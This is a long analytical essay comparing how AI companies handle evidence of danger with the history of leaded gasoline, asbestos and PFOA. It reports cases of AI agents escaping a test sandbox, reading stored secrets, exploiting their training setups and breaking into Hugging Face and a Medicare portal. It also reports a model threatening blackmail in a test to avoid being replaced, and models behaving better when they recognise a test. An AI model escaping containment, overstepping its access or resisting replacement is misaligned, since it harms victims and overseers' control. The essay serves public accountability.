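
Some organisations get closer access to AI models than ordinary users do. The best-known private one is METR, an American non-profit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might escape human control. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Donors pay most of its costs, and a contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a small part of its income.

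METR still depends on the companies in other ways. METR's *Featured Research* states that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. METR was then still willing to take limited donations from individual employees of AI companies, so its present rule is stricter. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop giving it early access to models, though it could not cut METR's salaries.

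So far, this dependence has not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome results. *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools improved their productivity. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It published recommendations on the tests OpenAI ran before releasing a model's weights, together with OpenAI's response. For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape the companies' control. No lead or asbestos manufacturer allowed anything similar while sales were growing. But the AI companies took part voluntarily and could refuse next time.

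The right to publish matters as much as the money. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, the group said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because the company had shared sensitive information, and that this was not true of its other reports. The condition closely resembles the veto that Ethyl obtained from the Bureau of Mines, although readers learned about this one at once. A company has a fair reason to check that a report does not reveal its trade secrets, but it could also use a right of approval to remove a bad result.

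Evaluators who take company money may have to hide the funding. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote to test models. Epoch's agreement kept it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Epoch later said it should have insisted on more openness.

Philanthropy now provides most of Epoch's money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds a lot of other research on AI risk. This frees Epoch from relying on the companies but makes it depend heavily on one donor. The foundation's main backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

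The UK AI Security Institute avoids these funding problems because it is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. But no British law requires companies to give it their models before release, so it too relies on their cooperation and has to keep their secrets.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators might see internal data that other outsiders cannot. But access does the public little good if an evaluator needs a sponsor's permission to publish, as Gardner did at Saranac. The new evaluators will be better placed than he was only if they can report a danger without the company's approval and the company cannot dismiss them for doing so.

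### Open-weight models and independent critics

Some developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have released models whose weights anyone can download. These open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. A scientist can run one without telling its maker, look at its internal workings, remove its safeguards to see how well they held, and give other scientists the identical model to check the result. If a danger arises from how companies generally build these systems, outsiders can probably find it in an open-weight model soon after it appears in a closed one.

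Open-weight models are a strong check on company control, and critics of lead had no check as strong until Patterson built his clean laboratory. But the downloaded weights do not include a closed company's safeguards or its records of how customers use the product. A delay of a few months matters little for a slow harm but could matter a great deal if a model helps someone attack a power grid. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, and their makers can stop releasing them.

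Critics of AI companies have been able to publish and find funding, which is further evidence against a monopoly. Birhane and colleagues used a paper at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of AI, to complain that technology companies sponsor the field's main conferences, including FAccT. Abdalla and Abdalla presented their comparison with the tobacco industry at another conference that Birhane and colleagues named. Foundations paid for much of this work, including the study by Strauss and colleagues. In the 1940s, by contrast, Randolph Byers dropped his research on lead-poisoned children after the lead industry threatened to sue him. Critics of AI companies have faced pressure too, but nobody has silenced them as a group.

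AI companies pay for a substantial minority of AI research, control the most useful data on how people use AI, and decide how much outside evaluators may see. The evidence does not show, however, that their money has changed what scientists conclude about the dangers of AI.

### How to test for influence on findings

Researchers have tested this in other fields. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on passive smoking and compared their conclusions with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. All of these authors could draw on the same published studies, so differences in the evidence probably don't explain the gap.

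A similar test for AI would compare studies with and without company funding that measure the same behaviour in the same version of a model, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice. Open-weight models would suit this best because no company can alter them between studies. The comparison should treat free access as a separate kind of support, because a group such as METR takes free tokens but no company money. It should also follow individual scientists before and after their first company grant. If their results became more favourable to the company afterwards, the money probably influenced them. If their results were already favourable, the company probably picked people who agreed with it.

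Even if the funded and unfunded studies agreed, the companies could still be steering research away from awkward questions, as Kehoe did. To detect that, someone would have to compare what companies study internally with what they publish, rather than compare the studies' findings. Historians could do this for lead and asbestos only after archives and lawsuits had opened the files. Regulators could do it sooner for AI by requiring companies to register each safety study before it begins, as medical journals require for drug trials, so that outsiders would at least know which results never appeared.

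## The case that AI companies publicise danger instead of hiding it

The makers of leaded gasoline and asbestos denied or played down the danger of their products for as long as they could, but the heads of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

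Some critics think these warnings protect the business better than denial would. The executives say the warnings are sincere. If so, that is some reason for hope, because a company that publicly warns that its product might kill everyone seems to have little reason to hide smaller faults.

### The warnings as a strategy

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation, which is to talk about future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. Most industries, he writes, answered bad findings by calling for more research, as Meta and YouTube still did in a lawsuit over addictive design in March 2026. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down its risks.

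In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control what they had built. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech and praised voluntary rules seconds later. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it.

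His best evidence is which public statements the executives signed. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. Two months later, the leaders signed the extinction statement, which called for no restrictions.

The timing fits his theory less well. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, when he worked at Google. Neither man can have started warning about AI to weaken a European law first proposed in 2021, although both could have found the warnings useful later.

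The warnings also probably don't distract people from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. Legislators have less time than survey respondents and might react differently. But European legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Act after the Commission's first draft had included none, so fear of catastrophe probably brought these companies more regulation in that case.

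*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a narrower argument about safety tests. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, and promise stronger safeguards if it does. They also call the science of testing "nascent", and so too young for lawmakers to write detailed rules about. Both descriptions favour voluntary promises over law. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its safety policy "will not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model. They don't claim that the tests protect no one, or that the companies are insincere. The two descriptions are compatible, because a young science can be good enough to detect some dangers but too immature for a fixed legal standard, but a company that uses both can always find a reason to keep safety decisions for itself.

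An earlier version of this criticism concerns harms that nobody can see. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to race or sex. Unless the system gives its reasons, the applicant has no basis for a complaint. He argues that governments and companies define safety as the absence of visible accidents, so a system that discriminates without anyone noticing could still pass as safe. Similarly, a child who lost a few IQ points to lead had no visible injury to complain about.

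Critics also say the warnings promote the product, since a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale when Amodei issued his latest warning. Quartz had already called an essay he published in January 2026 a "positioning statement".

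Publicising danger can lose a company money, even if it is meant as advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that the American government's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The companies did not choose these restrictions, but a firm that repeatedly tells the government its products are dangerous should expect some.

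### The warnings as sincere

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly because, he said, the danger had grown. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

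He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing either.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how he expects openness to spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, being open about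 danger helps a company hire, so a sincere company and a calculating one would behave alike.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI research might soon be largely automated and outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that research. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and many researchers with no products to promote. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, added that safety work might fail to keep up with new releases.

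The signatories chose cautious words. As The Decoder notes, they did not ask for a pause, and they disagree about much else. They named no company, model or accident, although OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack days before. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24 percent) are anonymous. Some of these signatories may value their privacy, but others may have thought that signing could hurt their careers, even though their bosses had signed.

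Worried employees make secrets harder to keep. At Johns-Manville, a few doctors, lawyers and managers had seen the medical files, and most stayed silent for decades. AI companies have also tried to restrict what employees say. The Hill reported in 2024 that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone but the companies.

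Private correspondence, which did the most damage to the asbestos makers, provides some evidence that AI developers have not hidden the danger. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015. Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. His private view matched what he was saying in public, whereas Sumner Simpson and Vandiver Brown had agreed in private to keep asbestosis out of the press. The email also shows that Altman already treated the danger as a reason to build the technology himself.

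A sincere warning can still benefit the person who gives it. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto takes him at his word in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But he also thinks that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now dominate the most advanced work, and that a slowdown that bound everyone equally might help them stay ahead. He quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

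### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into systems without permission. The way those cases became public is better evidence of the companies' openness than anything their leaders have written.

The Hugging Face attack is the most fully documented. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The tests were supposed to run in a sealed environment with no internet access. The dates below come mainly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI's staff, and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

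| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the tests continue | Nothing |
| 4 July | Agents cause an outage. OpenAI repairs the flaw and tells the software's maker | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affects it | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents |
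| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its own agents were responsible | Nothing new |
| 21 July | | OpenAI admits responsibility |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR publish reports |

Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it first. OpenAI found out that it was responsible almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

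OpenAI then went public within about a day, far faster than any disclosure in the history of lead or asbestos. But a team there had known for eight weeks that agents could escape the test environment. Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed by late May, so OpenAI could reasonably have treated the escape as an internal fault at first. That position is harder to defend after the alert of 27 June.

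The company's first account was also incomplete. It described models so fixated on a test that they broke out to look for the answers. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators then counted about 17,600 hostile actions over several days. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, although Hugging Face said the agents had entered a Modal customer's system, not Modal's own.

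The August reports contained many other embarrassing details. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Constantin recounts that it also admitted its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents had read 956 of the company's own stored secrets, including the passwords for the tool that raised the alert in June.

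METR published its own investigation on the same day. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. An outsider was therefore able to examine the records and publicly correct the company's first explanation within six weeks, something LeRoy Gardner's sponsors never allowed at Saranac.

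OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it and had its own records. OpenAI's report is therefore not evidence that the company publishes its failures without being forced to. But the law may not have required such a detailed report. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally.

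OpenAI was slower to disclose a breach when the victim had not gone public. In June its agents broke into an online portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, a delay of between ten days and nearly six weeks. If it knew before 26 August, when it published a long report on another breach, it did so without having told the government about this one. The delay was short compared with Johns-Manville's, but an agency needs to know at once if someone has entered its systems.

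Google did worst by this measure, confirming an incident from May only after journalists reported it. Yet Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and publicly supported Amodei's essay in September 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. This was nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so the Hugging Face affair may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish what it already knew. Amodei later cited Anthropic's incidents as evidence that the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

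All four cases eventually became public, and nobody knows how many others have not. The companies' record would look good even if they were hiding most of their accidents, as long as no victim or journalist had found out.

### A general danger and a specific fault

Leaders' warnings about AI are poor evidence of whether their companies will report accidents. A warning that AI might someday threaten humanity applies equally to every competitor, names no victim and gives nobody grounds to sue. Admitting that the company's own model has just broken into a government website can drive away customers and invite an investigation. People can act on that kind of specific admission, but not on a general warning. In June 2026, for example, Hugging Face needed to know that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet.

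Kehoe shows that someone can acknowledge one danger and deny another. Nedrelow found from Kehoe's letters that he warned colleagues, mostly in private, about the danger of lead paint to children. He publicly discouraged its use only after other doctors had generally accepted that it poisoned children. His sponsor, Ethyl, sold lead for gasoline, not for paint. In 1966 he told the Senate that there was better evidence than ever that leaded gasoline was "not a present hazard".

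The comparison with AI is loose, because Kehoe warned privately about other companies' products, while Amodei and Altman warn publicly about an industry they lead. Nedrelow is also a student summarising a few letters. But Kehoe's case shows that even sincere concern about a hazard does not guarantee candour about the product that pays one's salary.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and known faults, fall between the two kinds of admission because they contain specific findings. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read invented emails saying that a new model would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened in 84 percent of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model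 few other options. No asbestos maker published anything comparable about a product it was launching.

The company still chooses what goes into a system card and when to publish it. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, about three weeks after people could use the model. A critic could also say that disclosing a model's blackmail attempts advertises how clever it is. OpenAI's admission that staff saw an alert and let the tests continue is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it makes the company look careless without making the product look better.

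### How to tell strategy from sincerity

Incidents that only the company could have noticed would be the best evidence of whether its warnings are sincere, because it could stay silent about them at little risk. Until recently, outsiders had no way to count these incidents. Anthropic says outside evaluators have now begun work inside the company, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists reporting incidents among their tasks. If the evaluators publish a yearly count of serious incidents, anyone can compare it with the number the company announced. A close match would be evidence of sincerity. If the company announced only incidents that outsiders had witnessed, its warnings would look much more like public relations.

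If Kayser-Bril's theory is right, companies will talk freely about dramatic dangers and say little about ordinary ones, such as biased decisions or users who become dependent on a chatbot. But people who sincerely fear extinction most might do the same, so a shortage of research on ordinary harms is weak evidence for the theory. A company measuring such a harm, finding it serious and keeping the result to itself would be much stronger evidence.

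A warning is also more believable when the company giving it has something to lose by doing so. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Zvi replies that it only sometimes does the right thing when that means a sacrifice. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the dates and the sums. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to disclose its risks. An honest company could reasonably want such a law, since it would otherwise suffer alone for its honesty, but his support for one also suggests that he does not expect his rivals to disclose enough voluntarily.

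Internal messages would reveal more than any of this. Historians could judge Simpson and Brown because lawyers obtained their 1935 correspondence. The equivalent for OpenAI would be whatever its staff wrote between learning of the Medicare breach in August and telling the government on 10 September. They may have spent those weeks checking the facts or discussing how long they could wait.

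## Which mechanisms need slow-acting harm

OpenAI took at most six weeks to tell the government about the Medicare breach. Johns-Manville kept diagnoses from sick workers for more than twenty years, and it could do so because asbestos takes decades to kill. Whether an AI company could hold out that long depends on what made the harm from lead and asbestos "slow". The word covers four properties, and a product can have some of them without the others:

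- **Delay before injury.** Years pass between exposure and illness.
- **Gradual accumulation.** No single dose does noticeable damage, but the doses add up.
- **Victims known only as statistics.** Researchers can estimate how many people a product has harmed but cannot say which ones.
- **Difficulty of tracing cause.** Other things produce the same injury, so a doctor or a court cannot tell what caused it in a particular person.

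Lead and asbestos differed a good deal on these points, and so did the separate diseases that each one caused:

| Harm | Delay | Builds up gradually? | Victims only statistics? | Cause hard to trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of TEL workers, 1924 | Days to weeks | Hardly | No | No |
| Lower IQ from exhaust | Years, until a child takes tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestosis | 10–20 years or more | Yes | No | Somewhat, since it resembles tuberculosis |
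| Lung cancer from asbestos | 20–30 years | Yes | Mostly | Yes, because of smoking |
| Mesothelioma | 30–40 years | Less so, since light exposure can be enough | No | No |

Mesothelioma can be traced to asbestos even forty years after the exposure, but nothing about the loss of a few IQ points identifies its cause. Type Investigations (2000) argues that the makers of leaded gasoline could deny its dangers because nobody could immediately quantify them. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Yandell Henderson had already pointed out at the May 1925 hearing that illness from inhaled lead dust was difficult to diagnose.

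The delay before harm appeared therefore gave asbestos companies more time before they had to pay damages, which eventually bankrupted the largest of them. The difficulty of tracing cause helped the makers of leaded gasoline avoid ever paying comparable damages for the harm to children.

### What delay is worth to a company

Money due later is worth less today, because a company can invest it in the meantime. If the company earns a return *r* each year, a liability *L* due in *t* years has a present value of *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 8 percent a year, $1 billion due in thirty years has a present value of about $99 million, compared with about $926 million if it is due in one year.

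Suppose a product earns $50 million a year for thirty years. Discounted at 8 percent a year, those profits are worth about $563 million today. A $1 billion bill due at the end of the thirty years is equivalent to about $99 million today, so a manager who expects it would still sell the product, at a gain of more than $460 million. If the bill were due after one year, it would be equivalent to about $926 million today, more than the thirty years of profits are worth.

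DuPont, one of the companies behind Ethyl, later faced a choice of this kind. It used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, and from 1951 to 2013 it released PFOA into the air, ground and water around a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct a 1984 meeting of DuPont executives. They already knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood, and they had just learned that it had reached the drinking water of nearby towns. They could stop using it, keep using it and install an incinerator, or change nothing. They chose the last option and then doubled production.

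Shapira and Zingales estimate that the incinerator would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money, including running costs. They put the harm to the 70,000 people living nearest at $369 million or more. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health studies between 1997 and 2017, but discounted to the time of the meeting at 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth only about $100 million. A manager who cared only about profit would therefore have bought the incinerator only if he thought the chance of having to make those payments was above 19 percent. If the same sums had been due at once, a 2 percent chance would have been enough.

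Nobody knows what chance of being caught the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was well below 19 percent, because the case against DuPont depended on four unlikely events, among them a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and a new legal rule in West Virginia. Even if each event had a 50 percent chance, all four would have happened only 6 percent of the time. But somebody might have caught DuPont another way, so this calculation proves less than they suggest. Their figures on enforcement are better evidence. In 1991 the EPA offered lower penalties to companies that submitted overdue reports of chemical risks. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so companies had evidently been withholding them without much fear of punishment.

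Delay also protects the people who make the decision. Of the 29 directors on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had written or received the documents, and found that reporters had linked only one of them to PFOA. He was the chief medical officer, and he had not made the decision. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and both companies praised his commitment to sustainability.

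Shareholders benefit in the same way, because a company that pays out its profits as dividends rarely gets them back when claims arrive. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962, eleven years before the first federal limits on lead, and kept what they had earned from it over nearly four decades. DuPont eventually moved its PFOA business into a separate company. When Manville's victims finally filed claims, the company's trust could pay them only a tenth of what they were owed.

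A company can also postpone studying a possible harm. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study people exposed to PFOA, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

The case came to light because some of the harm was sudden. DuPont had dumped so much PFOA in a landfill beside a family's farm that their animals died, and the family sued. By contrast, Shapira and Zingales estimate that PFOA caused about one extra case of testicular cancer a year among the 70,000 people living nearby, an increase that local doctors could easily have missed.

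### The deaths of 1924 as a natural test

Something similar happened with leaded gasoline in 1924, sixty years before the meeting at DuPont. The same companies exposed both factory workers and the public to the same lead compound. The workers breathed it in concentrated form, and some went mad and died within days. Motorists and pedestrians breathed exhaust from gasoline that contained very little of it, and noticed nothing.

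Officials reacted quickly to the workers' deaths. Kovarik recounts that a medical examiner called the district attorney when the first man died, and that New Jersey's labour officials shut the Bayway plant in early November. The bans on sales followed within weeks of the deaths. A grand jury investigated until February 1925 and brought no charges. Kettering later recalled that the companies' directors were "in a blue funk over the whole thing".

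Even sudden deaths did not always cause a scandal. Workers had been dying at the Dayton and Deepwater plants since September 1923, but it took five deaths within a week, at one plant close to New York's newspapers, for anyone outside the companies to connect the cases.

The companies recovered by separating the danger to workers from the danger to the public. Midgley told reporters that the "extremely dilute product" had been on sale for more than a year at over 10,000 filling stations and garages without any reported ill effects. The *New York Times* agreed in an editorial that November, comparing TEL to explosives, which factories kept making although the work was dangerous. On this view, once engineers had made the plants safer, the only remaining question was whether diluted lead hurt anyone. The 1926 committee found no sign that it did, and sales resumed.

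Henderson had made the companies' task a little easier in October 1924, when he told reporters that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could poison passers-by and drive them mad. Kovarik records no such accident. Six months later, Henderson warned, accurately, that the poisoning would be too gradual for anyone to notice.

The test is imperfect because the public's exposure was much lighter as well as slower to act, and people had some reason to think a light dose harmless. But it shows which of the companies' methods worked without slow-acting harm. While the deaths were in the headlines, the companies blamed the workers for carelessness, used a government report whose release they controlled, and claimed that no other additive would work. These methods did not prevent the bans, but they helped the companies survive until attention moved from exposure in the factories to exposure on the streets.

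### If an AI catastrophe came suddenly

One argument against the comparison with lead and asbestos is that makers of frontier AI have every reason to prevent a catastrophe. If an AI system shut down a power grid, people would notice within minutes, investigators would have computer records to examine, and the company could expect claims the following year instead of thirty years later. If the system escaped human control altogether, the executives might die with everyone else and gain nothing from the company's profits.

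The history of self-driving cars suggests that companies have more reason to make a product safe when its harms are easy to trace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, became the leader. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety records helped cause those failures, because people can easily blame a crash on the car. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over whether the product causes the harm and companies have had much less reason to change. Shapira and Zingales similarly say that reputation restrains companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain.

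Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay, compares how quickly governments acted against different hazards. A laboratory accident in 1913 showed what mustard gas does to skin, armies used it in 1917, and a 1925 treaty banned its use in war. The ban came twelve years after the accident, while action on leaded gasoline took about fifty years. But the treaty came after the gas had injured soldiers on a large scale, and it still let countries make and store the gas. Mustard gas also had almost no civilian use. Dynamite, the essay's other example, killed just as suddenly, but sales continued because miners and builders needed it. Obvious danger alone does not end sales of a useful product, and frontier AI has far more uses than dynamite.

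It also isn't always clear who caused a sudden harm. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. If someone used a downloaded model on a private computer to help design a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model.

Executives who consider a disaster improbable can discount it as heavily as asbestos executives could discount distant claims. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion bill next year counts as about $93 million today, slightly less than a certain $1 billion bill in thirty years. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it kills. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company might "take down civilization with it", so it would be little comfort that carelessness eventually ruins a firm.

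The risk of death deters executives more than the risk of losing money, but people do take it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Midgley as an example of an inventor who persuaded himself that something dangerous was safe. He was poisoned by his own product and went on promoting it. Many AI executives, by contrast, acknowledge the danger and continue, according to the essay. Their behaviour makes sense if they think somebody else would build the technology anyway, as Altman thought in 2015, because by stopping they would lose the business without being any safer.

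### If the only evidence comes before the catastrophe

People who think the comparison holds can accept that an AI catastrophe would be sudden and obvious, because their concern is the years before it. While the only evidence is precursor evidence, meaning signs of danger that appear before anyone gets hurt, such as tumours in test animals or harmful behaviour in a model's safety tests, a company can sell the product and dispute the warnings, and critics have no victim to point to. Asbestos makers had such a period because of the latency between exposure and illness, and with a sudden catastrophe the period lasts until the day it happens.

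Regulators have relied on precursor evidence before, and its use was disputed every time. Bridbord and Hanson recall that in February 1972, EPA's first proposal to limit lead in gasoline for health reasons rested partly on changes in the blood. Above about 40 µg/dL, lead interfered with the production of heme, the iron compound that lets red blood cells carry oxygen. EPA treated this as an early step towards the nerve damage that doctors saw at higher levels. Hanson had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support the rule, because few studies yet backed that reasoning.

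Animal tests were even harder to interpret. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of chemical regulation, describes the disputes over them in the 1970s. A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration applied it to artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the rats had received unrealistically large amounts. Federal agencies estimated very different risks from the same studies because they made different assumptions about the effects of small doses.

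The predicted harm to people can depend heavily on that assumption. As a simplified example, suppose a chemical gives tumours to 10 percent of rats, and people receive a thousandth of the rats' dose. The rat result is consistent with risk falling in proportion to dose and with risk disappearing below some threshold. In the first case, the chemical will give tumours to 1 person in 10,000, or 20,000 people in a population of 200 million. In the second, it will give tumours to nobody if the human dose is below the threshold.

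The critics were sometimes right. Researchers later found that saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people, and the American government took it off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Other animal results did apply to people. LeRoy Gardner found tumours in mice exposed to asbestos long before doctors agreed that it caused cancer.

Safety tests of AI models raise a similar difficulty. In a test that left it few other options, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. There is no accepted way to estimate from that figure how likely blackmail is in ordinary use, so one reader can call the test artificial while another can say that a model with millions of users will eventually meet a similar situation. According to the essay on chemicals, a developer who chooses the test may already have determined the result.

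AI researchers have one advantage over toxicologists, because they can test the product itself instead of an animal, and can repeat the test thousands of times. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which is a problem no toxicologist had. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and think that AI will help detect it.

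"AI as Normal Technology" calls the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model's own aims "speculative," meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The paper argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The asteroid example fits AI only in part, because the asteroid's orbit stayed the same while astronomers measured it, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

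Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a system that broke rules to pursue its goal would face "immediate shutdown and redesign" long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The Hugging Face attack partly tests this prediction. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert, and the company paused some training and strengthened its controls only after the agents attacked another firm. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have already disproved some of their forecasts, and names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger.

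*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state's governor not to wait for injuries. It recommended that lawmakers consider predictions, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened, partly because some harm from AI might be irreversible.

The best reason to take this argument seriously is that an AI disaster might be irreversible. Governments let leaded gasoline poison people for half a century, but they could still correct the mistake, and Americans' blood lead fell quickly once they did. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct that mistake. It therefore matters a great deal whether smaller accidents happen first and whether people act on them. The breaches of 2026 suggest that smaller accidents do happen first.

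### Dependence, lost skills and psychological injury

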